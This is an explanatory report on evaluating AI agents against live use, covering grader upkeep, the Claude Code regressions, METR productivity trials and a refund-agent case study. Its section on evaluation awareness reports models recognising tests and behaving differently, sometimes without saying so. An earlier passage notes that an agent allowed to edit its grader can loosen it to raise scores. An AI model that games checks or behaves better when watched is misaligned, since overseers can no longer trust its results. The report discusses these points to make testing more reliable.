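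The share of tax returns with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later. Returns from new clients were new tasks, so the agent can't have improved by memorizing old ones, and the work was getting harder over the season. But the account comes from the companies that built the product, and there was no comparison group. The filed return is also an imperfect answer key, because it began as the agent's draft, so any error the accountant missed counts as correct.

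Srinivasan and colleagues recognize that the grader may be wrong, for example when it counts an accountant's personal preference as an error, and they let Codex propose changes to it. This is useful but risky, since loosening a grader is often the easiest way to raise a score. A team should review grader changes separately from agent changes, then rescore the old and new agents with the same grader.

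Evidence from real products like this one is still rare. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found many controlled tests but much less evidence from real engineering work or long-term operation.

### Who looks after the suite

Anthropic tried several arrangements and had the most success when a dedicated team owned the eval infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks and ran the evals. It also encourages product managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, using a coding agent to help with the files. For the refund agent, support workers could describe a case that went wrong, and a developer could check the resulting task against its reference solution before adding it.

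Adding evals indiscriminately can make the agent worse. LangChain warns that every eval a team keeps influences the agent's behavior, because developers will adjust the prompt until the agent passes. An eval for something no customer cares about can therefore waste effort and push the agent in the wrong direction. LangChain explains what each eval measures and labels it by the ability it tests, so developers can more easily question an old eval later and run only the group they need.

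The team should remove a task from the suite if another task already tests the same thing, or if the policy behind it changes and nobody updates the task. The choice is harder for tasks that every version passes or every version fails. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) points out that these use up the testing budget but help little in choosing between versions. Tasks that always pass can still show that a change broke something, so they belong in the regression eval. Tasks that always fail may be broken. If they aren't, the team can set them aside and try them again with the next model.

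### Keeping tasks in portable files

A suite can outlast the software that runs it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) announced new features for the company's hosted Evals platform. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the platform. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing evals became read-only on 31 October, and the shutdown was scheduled for 30 November.

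OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, which it agreed to buy in March (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it will remain open source. Promptfoo stores evals in a configuration file that a team can keep next to the agent's code.

*Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, an OpenAI guide (2026), tells developers to recreate their evals by hand. It warns that text-similarity scores may differ in Promptfoo, and advises developers to validate any recreated grader, especially a model judge, before using it to look for regressions. A team that switches tools should therefore rerun its last release in the new one instead of comparing new scores with old ones.

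Tasks are much easier to move if the team keeps them in ordinary files. For each refund task, the files should include the starting database, the customer's instructions, the shop's policy, the expected result and the reference solution. They should also include the trials that experts labeled to calibrate the model judge, since the team will need them to check the judge after the move.

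## Comparing test results with live use

Even a carefully maintained test suite contains only situations that somebody thought of or copied from an earlier failure. Real customers will create others. They may send a photograph instead of a description, or leave a conversation and come back two hours later. The team can add these cases once it knows about them.

Some effects would not show up in a test suite, however large. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, which had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and found more changes that needed revision. A test of one agent on one task can't measure how much work the agent creates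 for the person who checks the result.

### Sources of evidence from live use

Anthropic's guide to evals compares most of the methods in this table. It leaves out staged release, in which a team gives a new version to a small share of users, then to more if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results.

| Method | What it detects | How fast | What it misses |
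| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Errors, delays and anything else that software can count | Minutes to days | A wrong refund that looks like a right one, since live requests come without an expected answer |
| User reports | Problems nobody anticipated, with real examples | Hours to weeks | Minor faults, and faults the user hasn't noticed |
| Reading live transcripts | Subtle faults and the reasons for failures | Usually weekly | Rare failures, and anything that happens outside the conversation |
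| Staged release | Serious faults, while they affect few users | Hours to weeks | Rare faults and small losses of quality |
| A/B test | Which version gives users better results | Days or weeks | Why the results differ |

The speed of the last two methods depends on traffic. Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests a day and gives a new version of the agent to 5% of customers, so the new version handles ten requests a day. A fault that affects one request in ten will typically appear on the first day, but one that affects one in 200 will take 20 days on average to appear once.

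An A/B test that splits requests evenly between two versions would need about two days to detect a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90%, with the same power and threshold as in the earlier calculations. Detecting a rise from 90% to 92% would take about a month. If success means that the customer doesn't write again within two weeks, both tests would need another two weeks.

Monitoring can catch some serious faults much sooner than a customer would. For example, code can flag every conversation in which the agent announces a refund but the payment system has no record of one. The team would then learn about a false confirmation within minutes.

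### Three regressions in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three separate changes to the company's products. None of them affected the API through which developers use the models directly, so a benchmark run through the API would not have detected the problems.

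In the earliest change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered Opus 4.6's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's evals, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged this trade-off worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, and it later set the default for the new Opus 4.7 higher still.

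The evals measured the loss of quality but couldn't show whether users would accept it in exchange for speed. Usage data showing that most people had kept the new default could also have misled Anthropic, because it would have looked like approval.

On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting it on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools. The bug also made the prompt cache less effective, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits early.

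Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests or employees' own use of the product. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was internal to Anthropic. The other, a change to how Claude Code displays the model's thinking, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

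Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code. In a test on the faulty change, the reviewer with this added access found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6.

The refund suite probably misses the same problem, because its simulated customer answers immediately. The team could test for it with a task in which the customer goes to look for her postcode, the test clock moves forward two hours, and the agent must still remember which order she meant.

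The last regression came from a line in the prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evals showed no loss, so Anthropic released the line with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic used a broader set of evals to measure the effect of removing lines from the prompt. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

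The original evals were evidently too narrow. But the 3% drop could also be luck, since identical runs of a 500-task benchmark can differ by that much. Luck is less likely because both models dropped, though Anthropic doesn't say how many evals or trials it ran. Anthropic now intends to run a broad suite on each model for every prompt change. It will also roll out changes that might reduce intelligence gradually, with "soak periods" in which only a limited group gets the change for a while before wider release.

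The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. Releasing each change in stages to randomly chosen users would probably have helped, because the users still without it would have been a comparison group. Anthropic published its account three days after the last fix, too early to include evidence on whether the new precautions work.

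LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the decline, while users assumed the problem was on their end. People who blame themselves are less likely to report a problem, so Anthropic may also have received fewer useful reports. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, when users think a model has gotten worse, the cause is often a change in the surrounding software or infrastructure. A team that receives such complaints should check its recent releases before blaming the model.

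### Measuring whether users get more done

A user may gain little from an agent even when it completes its tasks, for instance if checking the work takes as long as doing it. In early 2025, when models already scored well on coding benchmarks, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI tools saved experienced programmers time.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

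In METR's study, developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. If METR had relied only on a questionnaire, it would have reported a substantial speedup.

These results are compatible with high benchmark scores. A coding benchmark usually counts how often an agent passes a set of tests on its own, whereas Becker and colleagues measured how long people took to produce work, including revisions after review, for projects with very high standards. They warned that the slowdown might not apply to other settings or future models. The tools they tested are now long out of date.

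A second trial, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

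METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse. METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than the measured one.

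A shop could make a similar mistake by comparing customers who chose the refund agent with customers who asked for a person. People with complicated requests may prefer a person, which would make the agent look better than it is. Random assignment solves this problem only if few people leave their assigned group.

METR has since tried other methods:

- **Transcripts.** In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model judge estimated how long the work in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken without AI. For the seven METR staff members who had produced them, the estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher calls this a soft upper bound and believes that the true gain in productivity is much lower.
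- **A survey.** In May, METR (2026) published answers from 349 technical workers. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that they wouldn't otherwise have considered worth doing. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.
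- **A fixed task.** In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Setting the task prevents participants from choosing jobs that suit AI, but one task is a narrow sample. Everyone also had an AI model, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

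Because speed and value are different, the shop should check how many refunds the refund agent handles and also whether its support workers have fewer cases to deal with, including the ones they have to correct.

### When a model recognizes a test

Test results can also differ from live results because the model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and it can invalidate a test. Willison (2025) quotes an example from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (the developer's report on the model and its testing). Anthropic withheld the full results of a suite that tempts the model to commit blackmail and other crimes, because the model often said it was being tested. The suite consisted of many variations on three scenarios, so Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized the test when it didn't say so.

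Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far. Searching transcripts for remarks about tests will miss some cases, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always mention it when it was aware of being tested. Monitoring live use may not fully make up for unreliable tests, because several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

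The findings on evaluation awareness come from tests of safety and alignment, where a model may have a reason to behave better under observation. It has less reason to handle an ordinary refund differently in a test. The identity check is a possible exception, because a model might follow the rule more carefully when a situation looks like a test than it would with a real customer. The shop in the refund environment also has only three orders, which is an obvious sign of a test. The team can make the test more realistic by filling the database with plausible records and using the wording of real requests. It should also compare how often the agent skips the check in tests and in live use. A higher rate in live use would show that the test result can't be relied on, though it wouldn't prove that the model had recognized the tests.

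### A monthly comparison

Anthropic recommends reading a sample of live transcripts every week. Once a month, the team can also use live runs to check its eval scores:

1. **Choose one kind of task**, such as refunds for damaged orders. Run the evals on the version of the agent that customers are using.
2. **Draw a random sample of live requests** of that kind, whether or not anyone complained. Take requests that are at least two weeks old, so that payments have arrived and dissatisfied customers have had time to write again.
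3. **Have support workers judge each run** by the success criteria used in the eval. They should look at the payment records as well as the conversation.
4. **Compare the success rates** overall and for each type of request.
5. **Explain the gap** by reading the live failures.
6. **Write new tasks** that reproduce the causes, and check that the agent fails them about as often as it fails the same requests in live use. If it passes them easily, they probably leave out something important.

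The following figures are invented. The eval has 40 tasks with five trials each, and the team reviews 200 live requests.

| Type of request | Trials passed in the eval | Successful live runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund due, order clear | 98 of 100 (98%) | 114 of 120 (95%) |
| Refund due, several orders could fit | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
| Refund not due | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
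| Total | 190 of 200 (95%) | 168 of 200 (84%) |

Part of the 11-point gap comes from the mix of requests. Unclear orders make up 30% of live requests but only 10% of the eval. If the eval had the same mix as live use, its pass rate would be

0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 92.3%

The mix therefore explains about 3 points of the gap. Of the remaining 8 points, 6 come from the lower success rate on unclear orders. That estimate is rough because the eval has only four tasks of this type, but 24 failures in 60 live requests are still worth investigating.

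Suppose the transcripts show that when the agent asks about an order, real customers often say something like "the black one", whereas the simulated customer always knows the order number. The team would then write several tasks in which the customer can only describe the item.

If the transcripts don't explain a gap, the team can replay some failed live requests in the test environment. If the agent passes them consistently there, the cause may be a difference between the live tools and the simulated ones. The reviewers may also be stricter than the graders, which the team can check by mixing some eval trials into the live sample without telling the reviewers which are which.

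Adding harder tasks will lower the next month's pass rate even if the agent hasn't changed. The team should therefore also run the previous month's version on the new tasks before concluding that the agent has become worse.
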